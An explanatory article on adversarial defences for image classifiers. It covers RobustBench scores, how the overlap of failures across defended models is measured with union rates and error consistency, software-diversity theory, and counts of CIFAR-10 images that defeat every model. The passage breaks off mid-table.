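# Do different adversarial defences succeed on different inputs? Shared successes, shared failures and the examples that defeat every method

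## Defences, attacks and what it means to be robust on one input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that give a picture one label from a fixed list. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice, so a picture that still shows a frog might be labelled "truck". Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. An undefended classifier on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, labels 94.78% of its test images correctly, but 0.0% under a standard set of attacks.

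A defence is any method meant to make adversarial alterations to an input harder to find or less harmful. Researchers usually compare defences by a single number, the percentage of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack.

### The attacker's budget

An attacker with no limits could simply swap the frog for a photograph of a truck, so the question only makes sense once somebody fixes which changes count. That set of permitted changes is the threat model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, write the set as Δ and define a successful adversarial perturbation as a change δ with

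$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta .$$

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, y is its correct label, and f gives one score per class. The attacker wins if the changed image scores highest for a class other than y. The attacker knows the whole model, including its weights (the "white-box" setting).

The most common test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, giving 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255. The maximum-norm (ℓ∞) budget limits the change to each value separately. At the usual setting of 8/255, every value may change at once, but none by more than 8, about 3% of the range.

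The Euclidean budget (ℓ2) instead caps the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the summed squares. The usual cap is 0.5, on a scale where the full brightness range is 1. An attacker can shift one colour value by half the range, or shift every value by a little over 2/255. Each budget allows some changes that the other forbids, but the Euclidean one is milder in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that leaderboard models averaged 76.36% under the Euclidean budget and 53.44% under the maximum-norm one, though the two averages cover different models, each listed under its own budget. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the customary maximum-norm cap is 4/255.

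These numbers are conventions. Croce and colleagues took them from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label "should stay the same" anywhere within the budget. They say that robustness to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient.

### One yes or no per image

Fix a model, a threat model and one image, and there is a yes-or-no question: does any permitted change make the model give a wrong label? If none does, the model is robustly correct on that image. Robust accuracy is the average of these answers over n test images:

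$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker is also allowed to change nothing, so an image that the model gets wrong from the start counts as a failure too. The top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 93.68% accuracy on untouched images and 73.71% under attack. Of the 10,000 test images, it mislabels 632 without any attack, mislabels another 1,997 only when they are attacked, and labels the remaining 7,371 correctly even under attack. An image that is misclassified after a one-step change and an image that is misclassified only at the full eight steps both count as zero.

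### What an attack can establish

For a large network, nobody can compute exactly whether any permitted change to a picture would make the model fail. Eight steps up or down give each colour value 17 possible settings, which makes roughly 10 to the power 3,780 permitted versions of one small picture, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore search for damaging changes. If they find one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on the altered picture. If they find none, a damaging change may still exist where they did not look. Every published robust accuracy found by attack is therefore an upper estimate, and further attacks can only lower it.

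The instructions included with RobustBench's software give an example in which a model classifies 58% of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly under one attack and 54% under a stronger one. Two images therefore changed from "robust" to "not robust", even though the model was the same.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes the direction in which a small change to the picture most increases the model's error, takes a step in that direction, moves the result back inside the budget if the step went too far, and repeats. How well this works depends on the step size, the number of steps and the measure of error, and for years every team chose its own. Cina, Rony and colleagues argue in *AttackBench* (2025) that comparisons are still biased, because each new attack beats its predecessors under a different set-up and computing budget.

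AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes most of those choices. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

- PGD with automatically adjusted steps, using cross-entropy, the ordinary training measure of error.
- The same search with a different measure, built from the gap between the right class's score and the best wrong one. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant does not affect it, whereas large scores can flatten cross-entropy until the gradient is useless.
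- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that carries the picture into a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and works only by trying changes and reading off the model's scores.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence. Each gets only the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts as robustly correct only if it survives all four. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool, but AutoAttack scores from different papers may not be quite comparable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, one of the four attacks, as too weak to matter and tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images. Its scores are about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's.

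### How defences work

**Adversarial training** puts the attack inside the training loop. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the idea in 2014. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write it in the usual form,

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x_i,y_i)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

which reads from the inside out. For each training image, find the permitted change that most raises the error L; then adjust the model's parameters θ to reduce the error on the changed images; then start again. Madry and colleagues made PGD the standard method for the inner step, and their CIFAR-10 model stands at 44.04% on RobustBench. The repeated attacks are expensive. Wang and colleagues cite a cost of 3 to 30 times that of ordinary training.

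TRADES, a 2019 variant by Zhang and colleagues, trains the model on an objective with two terms. One penalises wrong labels on the untouched image, the other penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the untouched and perturbed images, and a weight β sets the balance between them. With the same network design as Madry's model, it reaches 53.08% robust accuracy. A larger β is supposed to increase robustness and reduce ordinary accuracy, but the trade-off depends on the model. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising β from 2 to 6 lowered accuracy on untouched images from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β at 3 and then fell.

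Much of the later progress came from using more training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, and an adversarially trained network tends to fit them too closely, so several teams now add synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Wu and colleagues varied the ratio of generated to real images and kept everything else fixed. Under a 40-step PGD attack, their model was correct on 56.85% of test images when trained on real images alone, and on 73.77% when trained on nine generated images for every real one. The current leader on RobustBench used 300 million synthetic images. Defended models are still less accurate on unattacked images, and Bunzel put the average loss on CIFAR-10 at 7.59 percentage points compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design.

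**Purification** cleans the picture before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. In the diffusion-based version, the defender adds random noise to drown out the attacker's pattern, uses a generative model to remove the noise, and passes the result to the classifier. This is hard to attack because the noise differs on every run. Attackers respond by averaging gradients over many runs and by substituting a smooth approximation for any step that has no usable gradient (BPDA). *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which proposes one such purifier, tests it against both techniques as well as AutoAttack. Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports that one existing defence keeps 79.10% accuracy under AutoAttack but 48.83% under PGD, and only the lower figure can be close to the defence's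 true robustness.

**Certified defences** can prove that no change within the attack budget will alter the label on a given input, which an attack cannot do. One common method is to build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate as the picture changes. If the winning class leads by more than the whole budget could make up, the label cannot change. *LipShiFT* (2025) applies this method to vision transformers, a newer network design, and its attack tests use a budget of 36/255. Budgets in that line of work are measured in Euclidean distance, so this is less than a third of the usual 0.5.

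Proofs at the standard maximum-norm budget are possible, but they come with low accuracy. One small certified network on RobustBench correctly classifies only 44.73% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images. It has a proof for 32.24% of the test set and survives AutoAttack on 32.64%, which leaves only about forty images that AutoAttack fails to break but that have no proof. The network is far less robust than adversarially trained models that have no proofs.

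### RobustBench and the leading scores

RobustBench runs AutoAttack itself on the models that teams submit. It lists the result alongside the "best known" robust accuracy, which includes results from any outside attack that lowered accuracy further. Many of the models can be downloaded and rerun image by image. Croce and colleagues admit only models that have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying, because defences that break these rules often defeat the standard attacks without being much more robust. The second rule excludes purifiers that add random noise. The models on the leaderboard are therefore very largely adversarially trained, and Bunzel treats all of them as such. Bunzel counted 186 robust models there in July 2026, including 98 under CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 30 under ImageNet.

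The entries are also not independent of one another. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) started from the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models, and seven of those were related. They were two models, their two smaller versions and three more that other teams had built on them.

Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 result of 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 still led the leaderboard in April 2026. The runner-up, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same trained network that damps small variations in its internal signals. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which Bunzel quotes as the top score, but an attack adapted to the added operation lowers this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% for a large vision transformer, based on their own measurement. The April leaderboard does not list the model, but it is a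 plain adversarially trained network, and AutoAttack is usually reliable on those. The record is therefore between 73.7% and 75%, and it has hardly changed in two years.

The best result on ImageNet is less certain. The leaderboard's top entry at 4/255 is another MeanSparse model, with 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. The method also lost about two and a half points to an adapted attack on RobustBench's board for CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet figure may be slightly too high. Wang and colleagues claim 71.0% for a model with a billion parameters trained on over a billion web images. They measured it themselves, on the 5,000 test images that RobustBench's protocol prescribes, and it appears to be the highest published figure.

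Leaderboard percentages don't show whether two defences fail on the same images. Two models just below the CIFAR-10 leaders have robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69%, so each fails on about 2,900 of the 10,000 test images. If the second model fails on every image that the first does, it protects nothing that the first doesn't, and both fail on about 29% of the test set. If their failures don't overlap at all, then for every image at least one of the two models withstands the attack.

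## How overlap is measured, and how much of it chance would produce

Measuring how far two defences overlap requires each model's result on every image. These results fit naturally in a table with a row for each image and a column for each model, where a cell holds 1 if the model is robustly correct on that image and 0 if it isn't. The average of a column is that model's robust accuracy, but finding overlap means comparing the models' results within each row.

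### Reading across the rows

The models under comparison form the pool. Suppose the pool has m models and the test set has n images, and write r_ij for the cell of image i and model j. The number of models that are robustly correct on image i is then s_i = r_i1 + … + r_im, and every image belongs to exactly one of three sets:

$$\text{all-fail set}=\{i: s_i=0\},\qquad \text{all-robust set}=\{i: s_i=m\},\qquad \text{contested inputs}=\{i: 0<s_i<m\}.$$

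The union rate is the share of images on which at least one model in the pool is robustly correct:

$$\text{union rate}=1-\frac{|\text{all-fail set}|}{n}.$$

Take an invented test of 1,000 images. Model A is robustly correct on 700, model B on 680, and both are on 620. Those three numbers fix the rest:

| | B robust | B not robust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A robust** | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| **A not robust** | 60 | 240 | 300 |
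| **Total** | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

The all-robust set has 620 images, the all-fail set has 240, and 140 are contested. The union rate is 76%, six points more than A reaches alone. The attacker targeted each model separately, perhaps with a different altered image for each, and nobody had to choose which model's prediction to use, so the union rate is not the robust accuracy of any system built from A and B.

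### What the two accuracies settle by themselves

A and B have 1,380 successes between them and only 1,000 images to put them on, so they must share at least 380. They can't share more than 680, because B has no more than that. In general, if a and b are the two robust accuracies and J is the share of images on which both models succeed,

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\;\le\; J\;\le\;\min(a,b).$$

The union rate is a + b − J. For A and B it could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, so the all-fail set could contain anywhere from 300 images to none. For a larger pool, the all-fail share is at most the best model's failure rate and at least 1 minus the sum of all the accuracies. That lower bound is already negative for any two decent models, so it doesn't narrow the range.

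A useful reference point within that range is the overlap expected if A's and B's successes were independent. Both would then succeed on 0.70 × 0.68 = 47.6% of the images, or 476, and both would fail on 0.30 × 0.32 = 9.6%, or 96, so the union would be 904. The actual table has 144 more shared successes and 144 more shared failures than expected under independence. These surpluses are always equal because, with each defence's total fixed, every extra image on which both succeed requires another on which both fail.

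The all-fail set is therefore two and a half times as large as independence predicts. This ratio cannot be very large when models fail often. Even if B failed on every image that A fails on, the ratio would only be 300/96, or about 3.1.

### Error consistency

The two models have the same outcome on 860 of the 1,000 images. That sounds like close agreement, but independent models with these accuracies would already agree on 476 + 96 = 572. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for comparing people who sort the same cases into categories, subtracts that baseline:

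$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},\qquad p_{\text{exp}}=ab+(1-a)(1-b).$$

Here p_obs is the share of images on which the models both succeed or both fail, and p_exp is the share expected if their outcomes were independent. For A and B, kappa is (0.86 − 0.572)/(1 − 0.572) = 0.67. A value of 1 means identical outcomes on every image, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means the models tend to succeed on different images.

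*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied kappa to the right and wrong answers of image classifiers and called the result error consistency. It tested whether neural networks and people find the same pictures hard, using line drawings, silhouettes and pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. None of the pictures came from an adversarial attack. On the shape-and-texture pictures, people agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.331, while ResNet-50, a standard network, agreed with people at 0.068. The networks agreed with each other far more than people did. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between two networks of different design, one with 18 layers and one with 121. Geirhos and colleagues saw this high agreement as discouraging for attempts to gain much by combining networks.

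The accuracies limit kappa too. For A and B it can only lie between −0.45 and 0.95, and the range narrows as the accuracies move apart. For example, Madry's model has an accuracy of 44.04% and the RobustBench leader 73.71%. Even if the leader withstood the attack on every image that Madry's model withstands, their kappa would be only 0.44. For this pair, 0.44 would therefore mean the greatest possible overlap, not loosely related failures. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that kappa corrects for accuracy but still depends on it.

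*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) notes that if one classifier is right on everything or wrong on everything, kappa is 0 whatever the other does. An undefended network with 0.0% robust accuracy therefore has a kappa of 0 with every defended model, although it fails on every image that they fail on. The exception is a pair of such networks, for which kappa is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

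They also gave kappa a more concrete meaning. Imagine that the second classifier copies the first one's outcome with some fixed probability and otherwise succeeds or fails at random. If the two accuracies are equal, kappa is exactly the copying probability. If they differ, kappa is that probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. In the running example the factor is close to 1: B behaves as if it copied A's outcome on about 69% of the images. (If A is the one that copies, the answer is 66%. The factor depends on who copies whom.)

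Klein and colleagues also objected that published kappas usually lacked error bars, including those in *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), which compared vision models and people on heavily distorted photographs. They estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw n images at random from the test set with repeats allowed, recompute kappa, and do this many times to see how much it varies. With 400 images the 95% interval is still about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed an earlier ranking of 52 networks by agreement with people, the gap between networks and people held up, but every network's interval overlapped its neighbours'. They recommend at least 1,000 images and accuracies near 75%, never above 90%. Leading CIFAR-10 defences meet the accuracy condition quite well. For A and B, the usual large-sample formula gives a kappa between roughly 0.62 and 0.72. That range reflects only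 the choice of images, and retraining either model with a different random seed would add further uncertainty.

Klein and colleagues survey several refinements. Safak rescales kappa to the range that the two models' accuracies allow, so that a pair like Madry's model and the leader wouldn't score low merely because their accuracies differ. Martín Andrés and Álvarez Hernández correct a small statistical bias. Goel and colleagues compare the labels themselves, which separates two models that both call a frog a truck from two that give it different wrong labels. Ordinary error consistency counts both pairs as agreeing.

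Even with these changes, kappa treats shared successes and shared failures alike, which is a simpler problem for comparing defences. Two models with 70% robust accuracy and a kappa of 0.67 both fail on 23% of images, whereas two models with 30% robust accuracy and the same kappa both fail on 63%. Finding out how many images defeat both models requires counting them.

### Why separately trained models fail on the same images

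Software engineers faced this problem before machine-learning researchers did. For flight control and similar uses, they considered having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by majority vote. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two of them should both fail on one in a million. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a memorandum from NASA's Langley Research Center, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why that calculation is wrong even if the teams never communicate.

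Their argument carries over to classifiers almost word for word. Imagine the whole population of models that a given training method could produce, with different random seeds, for instance. Let t(x) be the share of that population that fails on image x. Now draw two models at random, separately. On this one image, each fails with probability t(x), and since the draws are separate, both fail with probability t(x)². Averaging over all images gives

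$$P(\text{both fail})=E[t^2]=\big(E[t]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(t).$$

The first term on the right is the independence prediction, the average failure rate squared. The second is the variance of t across images, which is zero only if every image that can come up is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and two unrelated models fail together more often than independence predicts. One model's failure is evidence that the image is hard, and the other model is more likely to fail on a hard image.

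Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if they were independent. They also note that whether failures are independent depends only on how much difficulty varies across inputs, not on how low the failure rate is.

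The spread could be much larger among images than among those coins. Suppose t is 0.9 on a quarter of the images and 0.1 on the rest. One model fails on 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%. Two fail together on 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 21%, compared with 9% if their failures were independent. For two models of equal accuracy drawn this way, kappa equals the variance of t divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average failure rate. Here kappa is 0.12/0.21, or 0.57, even with no copying or contact between the models.

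By the same reasoning, the chance that m models all fail is the average of tᵐ. The table below compares uniform difficulty, the example just given, and another example in which a fifth of the images defeat every model the method can produce.

| Models in the pool | t = 0.3 on every image | t = 0.9 on a quarter, 0.1 elsewhere | t = 1 on a fifth, 0.125 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
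| 2 | 9% | 21% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 8.7% | 20.0% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 3.0% | 20.0% |

*Share of images on which every model in the pool fails.*

The last two columns have the same failure rate for a single model and almost the same for a pair. Their kappas are 0.57 and 0.58, a difference far too small to detect on 1,000 images. Yet all ten models fail on 8.7% of images in one column and 20% in the other. Pairwise overlap is therefore a poor guide to how many images would defeat a large pool. As the pool grows, the all-fail share falls towards the share of images with t exactly equal to 1, and it takes many models to distinguish an image with t = 1 from one with t = 0.9.

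Experiments with software confirmed the basic prediction. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately at two universities and ran them on a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) recounts that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Majority votes among three versions were still on average ten times as reliable as single versions, although some three-version systems did worse than some single programs.

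Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same argument to redundant hardware, where the parts' operating conditions take the place of the inputs.

The model is of limited use for real defences, because it describes averages over a population and leaderboard entries are not drawn at random from one. For two particular models, the joint failure rate equals the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their failures, which for A and B is 0.096 + 0.144. This equation holds whatever the cause of the covariance. The 144 surplus images could come from shared difficulty, or from B's training having started from A's weights. The value of t depends on the training method, the attack and the budget as well as the image, just as Littlewood and colleagues stress that difficulty in software depends on the development process.

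Eckhardt and Lee's model also has no separate place for the fact that some models are simply better than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, does. Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019), in *β³-IRT*, describe its standard form, in which respondent i answers item j correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

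Here θ_i is the respondent's ability, δ_j is the item's difficulty, and a_j is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the probability rises with ability. If the respondents are classifiers and the items are images, the model can separate images that only weak classifiers get wrong from images that nearly all classifiers get wrong. A negative a_j marks an item that more able respondents get wrong more often, and Chen and colleagues use negative values to find noisy data. Their version extends the theory to the class probabilities that ordinary classifiers produce, but they did not test it on adversarial robustness.

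### When the methods differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the two programs come from different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, t_A and t_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[t_A\,t_B]=E[t_A]\,E[t_B]+\operatorname{Cov}(t_A,t_B).$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so models from two different methods can fail together less often than independent models would. This can happen when the images that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Suppose method A fails with probability 0.9 on one quarter of the images and 0.1 elsewhere, as before, and method B does the same on a different quarter. Each still fails on 30% of the images overall. A model from A and a model from B will both fail on 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 5% of the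 images, compared with 9% for independent failures and 21% for two models from the same method.

Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two software experiments. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for programs into which researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case contrived and doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

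Mixing methods has some value even when the correlation is positive. Because (t_A − t_B)² can't be negative,

$$E[t_A\,t_B]\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[t_A^2]+E[t_B^2]\big),$$

so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A-A pair and a B-B pair. If the two same-method pairs are equally good, mixing can only help. With five models and three such methods, Littlewood and Miller's result favours a 2-2-1 split over 3-1-1. But the guarantee is about an average, and if method B is much weaker than A, a second model from method A may cover more images than one from B. It also applies only when one success among the models is enough, as it is for the union rate. Under majority voting, mixing methods can make things worse.

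### The size and make-up of the pool

When a model is added to the pool, an image stays in the all-fail set only if the new model also fails on it, so the set can never grow and the union rate can never fall. The all-robust set cannot grow either. Suppose model C joins A and B. If C is a copy of A, the all-fail set stays at 240 images. If C withstands the attack on 30 of those images, the union rate rises from 76% to 79%, even if C is worse than A and B on everything else.

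A high union rate can mean little on its own. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes. Suppose each of ten "models" always gives the same answer, one for each class, so that one answers "frog" for every image. No perturbation can change their answers, so each is robustly correct on every image of its own class and has a robust accuracy of 10%. Together they have a union rate of 100% and an empty all-fail set, even though they are useless as classifiers. The all-robust set is just as easy to distort, since adding one undefended network with 0.0% robust accuracy empties it.

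Near-copies have the opposite effect. Seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models mentioned earlier were related, so a pool of all 24 covers fewer distinct attempts than its size suggests. The images in its all-fail set may seem to resist every approach when the pool includes only a few.

Differences in size, at least, have a fix. If f_i of the m models fail on image i, the expected all-fail share for a random selection of k models from the pool is

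$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{f_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

For A and B, this gives 31% with k = 1, which is their average failure rate, and 24% with k = 2. Using the same k makes it possible to compare a pool of eight models with a pool of forty. Plotting the all-fail share against k shows whether it is still falling or has levelled off. It may level off only because the remaining models are variations on those already counted.

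## Counts across many defended models

Papers on defences seldom list results image by image, so counts of the all-fail and all-robust sets are rare. The largest controlled count comes from Lee and Chung's *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026). They trained 60 models of each of four network designs and checked every model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

### Sixty models of each design

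The 60 models come from six training methods with ten random seeds each. Two are TRADES and Madry's adversarial training with PGD. The other four are forms of adversarial distillation, in which a "student" network is trained on perturbed images to match the class probabilities of an already robust "teacher" instead of the bare label. These four differ only in the teacher. All the teachers are RobustBench models, which Lee and Chung name by first author: Chen (56.94% robust accuracy), Gowal (63.38%), Rebuffi (64.20%) and Bartoldson, the current leader (73.71%).

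During adversarial training, robust accuracy on the training images often keeps rising after robust accuracy on test images has peaked, which is known as robust overfitting. To limit its influence, Lee and Chung took each model from the epoch, or full pass through the training data, at which its robust test accuracy was highest. They attacked every training image with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 and counted how many of the 60 models still gave the right label. They called an image "learnable" if all 60 did and "unlearnable" if none did. These are the all-robust and all-fail sets for the training data, and the rest of the 50,000 images are contested.

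| Network design | All 60 fail | All 60 succeed | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 (18.0%) | 19,385 (38.8%) | 21,636 (43.3%) |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 (10.4%) | 21,899 (43.8%) | 22,884 (45.8%) |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 (3.4%) | 19,610 (39.2%) | 28,693 (57.4%) |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 (3.1%) | 16,397 (32.8%) | 32,044 (64.1%) |

*CIFAR-10 training images, with the smallest network first. WRN stands for WideResNet, and the two numbers give its depth and its width.*

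All sixty models fail on thousands of the 50,000 images. Sixty independent models that each failed half the time would be expected to share no failures. The all-fail set shrinks by more than 80% from the smallest network to the largest, but the all-robust set doesn't grow by as much, because most of the shared failures become contested images, on which some models succeed and others fail.

The last row may be wrong. Lee and Chung repeated the count on CIFAR-100, and their WRN-34-10 figures are again 1,559 and 16,397. Both numbers are unlikely to match by chance, so one row is probably a copying error, but the paper doesn't show which. The separate counts for each training method still limit the possible CIFAR-10 values. One method's ten WRN-34-10 models all fail on only 2,579 images, and another's all succeed on only 20,188, so the all-fail share can't exceed 5.2% and the contested share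 must be at least 54%.

The other CIFAR-100 rows show the same trend. All 60 models fail on 29.5% of the training images with MobileNet-V2, 13.7% with ResNet-18 and 3.3% with WRN-28-10. The contested share rises from 49% to 65%. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, Lee and Chung used three methods and 30 models of a single design. All 30 models failed on 25.4% of the images and all 30 succeeded on 17.9%.

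The counts also depend heavily on the attacker's budget. Lee and Chung retrained and re-attacked the ResNet-18 models at five budgets:

| Budget | All 60 fail | All 60 succeed | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 (0.1%) | 36,654 (73.3%) | 26.6% |
| 4/255 | 642 (1.3%) | 31,025 (62.1%) | 36.7% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 (5.0%) | 26,242 (52.5%) | 42.5% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 (10.4%) | 21,899 (43.8%) | 45.8% |
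| 10/255 | 7,865 (15.7%) | 18,357 (36.7%) | 47.6% |

At the smallest budget, almost every image is classified correctly by at least one model. So very few of the 5,217 shared failures at 8/255 can be images that no ResNet-18 could fit under any attack.

### Differences between seeds and between methods

An image can be contested even if no two kinds of defence differ on it, because the same method can succeed with one random seed and fail with another. Lee and Chung list two counts for each method, which add up to less than 50,000. The counts presumably cover only the images on which all ten seeds agree, leaving out those whose outcome changed with the seed alone.

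| Training method | ResNet-18: all ten fail | ResNet-18: seeds disagree | WRN-28-10: all ten fail | WRN-28-10: seeds disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 16.7% | 31.4% | 5.6% | 46.4% |
| TRADES | 20.4% | 25.8% | 10.2% | 26.8% |
| Distillation, Chen | 20.9% | 11.1% | 19.5% | 7.7% |
| Distillation, Rebuffi | 17.3% | 17.3% | 13.9% | 9.3% |
| Distillation, Bartoldson | 15.0% | 29.8% | 6.5% | 36.4% |
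| Distillation, Gowal | 16.1% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 43.2% |
| All 60 models | 10.4% | – | 3.4% | – |

With plain adversarial training, changing only the seed changes the outcome on 31% of the images for ResNet-18. That is more than two-thirds of the images on which outcomes differ across all 60 ResNet-18 models. For WRN-28-10, the share is four-fifths. A large number of such images is therefore weak evidence that different defences have different strengths, because many of them would appear even if every model used the same defence.

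The students of the Chen and Rebuffi teachers agree far more across seeds, probably because these teachers' predictions on hard images are less certain. Lee and Chung measured the entropy of each teacher's predictions on the unlearnable images. Higher entropy means more uncertainty, and a teacher that gave all ten classes equal probability would score 2.30. The entropy was 1.906 for Chen, 1.582 for Rebuffi, 0.872 for Bartoldson and 0.198 for Gowal. For both designs in the table, the seeds disagree more as the teacher becomes more certain. There are only four teachers, but the pattern makes sense because an uncertain teacher doesn't push its students to fit the hard images, so random differences between seeds have less effect.

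Random seeds don't explain all the differences between methods. All ten WRN-28-10 students of the Chen teacher fail on 9,744 images, while all ten students of the Gowal teacher fail on only 2,713. So at least 7,031 images defeat every Chen student but not every Gowal student. Both groups have ten models, so the difference can't come from group size.

### Capacity and memorisation

Lee and Chung attribute the all-fail set to limited capacity. They argue that some images carry robust evidence of their class that a larger network can represent but a small one can't. They point out that the set shrinks as networks grow, so whether an image is "unlearnable" depends on the network design and budget as well as the image.

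They also prove what such a limit would do to training, using a simplified model with two classes. Each image consists of several patches. One patch carries the class signal along one of two directions, u or v, and the other patches contain random noise. The student can detect u, but its weights have no component along v, so it is blind to the signal in the v images. The proof compares two cases:

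- If every training image uses u, the student learns u, and its error under attack on new u images approaches zero.
- If a few training images use v, the student still learns u, but training keeps pushing it to reduce its error on the v images. It can do so only by memorising the noise in those particular pictures. An attacker can exploit the memorised noise, and the error under attack on new u images stays at about one half or more.

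A teacher that is confident about the v images has the same harmful effect as labels alone, while an uncertain teacher prevents it. This could explain why the best RobustBench model makes a worse teacher than a much weaker one. At 8/255, a ResNet-18 student reached 55.47% robust test accuracy with the Chen teacher and 44.39% with the Bartoldson teacher. But the theorem assumes the blindness to v, so it shows what would follow from limited capacity, not whether real networks fail on these images for that reason.

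The evidence from real images is mixed. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. By the end of training, the network robustly fit nearly 100% of the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell much as it had with the true labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did serious damage. The network evidently learns little that is useful from the unlearnable images, as the capacity account predicts.

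The same experiment also complicates the counts, because a network can be robustly correct on a training image simply by having memorised it, and larger networks memorise more easily. Choosing the best epoch reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. On CIFAR-100, all ten WRN-28-10 students of one teacher succeed on 80.4% of the training images, whereas a WRN-28-10 that Lee and Chung used as a teacher has 38.77% robust accuracy on test images under AutoAttack. The attacks differ in strength, but that can't explain a gap of more than 40 points. The drop in the all-fail share from 18% to about 3% must therefore reflect both better recognition and more memorisation, and the published counts don't separate the two.

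The attack is also fairly weak. In another of their experiments, a distilled ResNet-18 kept 54.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 49.62% under AutoAttack, so about one success in twelve disappeared. A stronger attack would enlarge the all-fail set and shrink the all-robust set. The pool of 60 models is also fairly narrow, since all six methods are forms of adversarial training and four share the same distillation procedure. It contains no purifiers or certified networks.

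### Counts on test images

Memorisation can't affect images that a model never saw in training. *RobustBench*'s downloadable models make a count on test images possible, and *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) provides one. It covers 17 robust CIFAR-10 models, mostly from RobustBench, and uses one of AutoAttack's four attacks, the PGD search based on the gap between class scores. At 8/255, the 10,000 test images divide as follows:

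| Outcome across the 17 models | Test images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | 2,471 | 24.7% |
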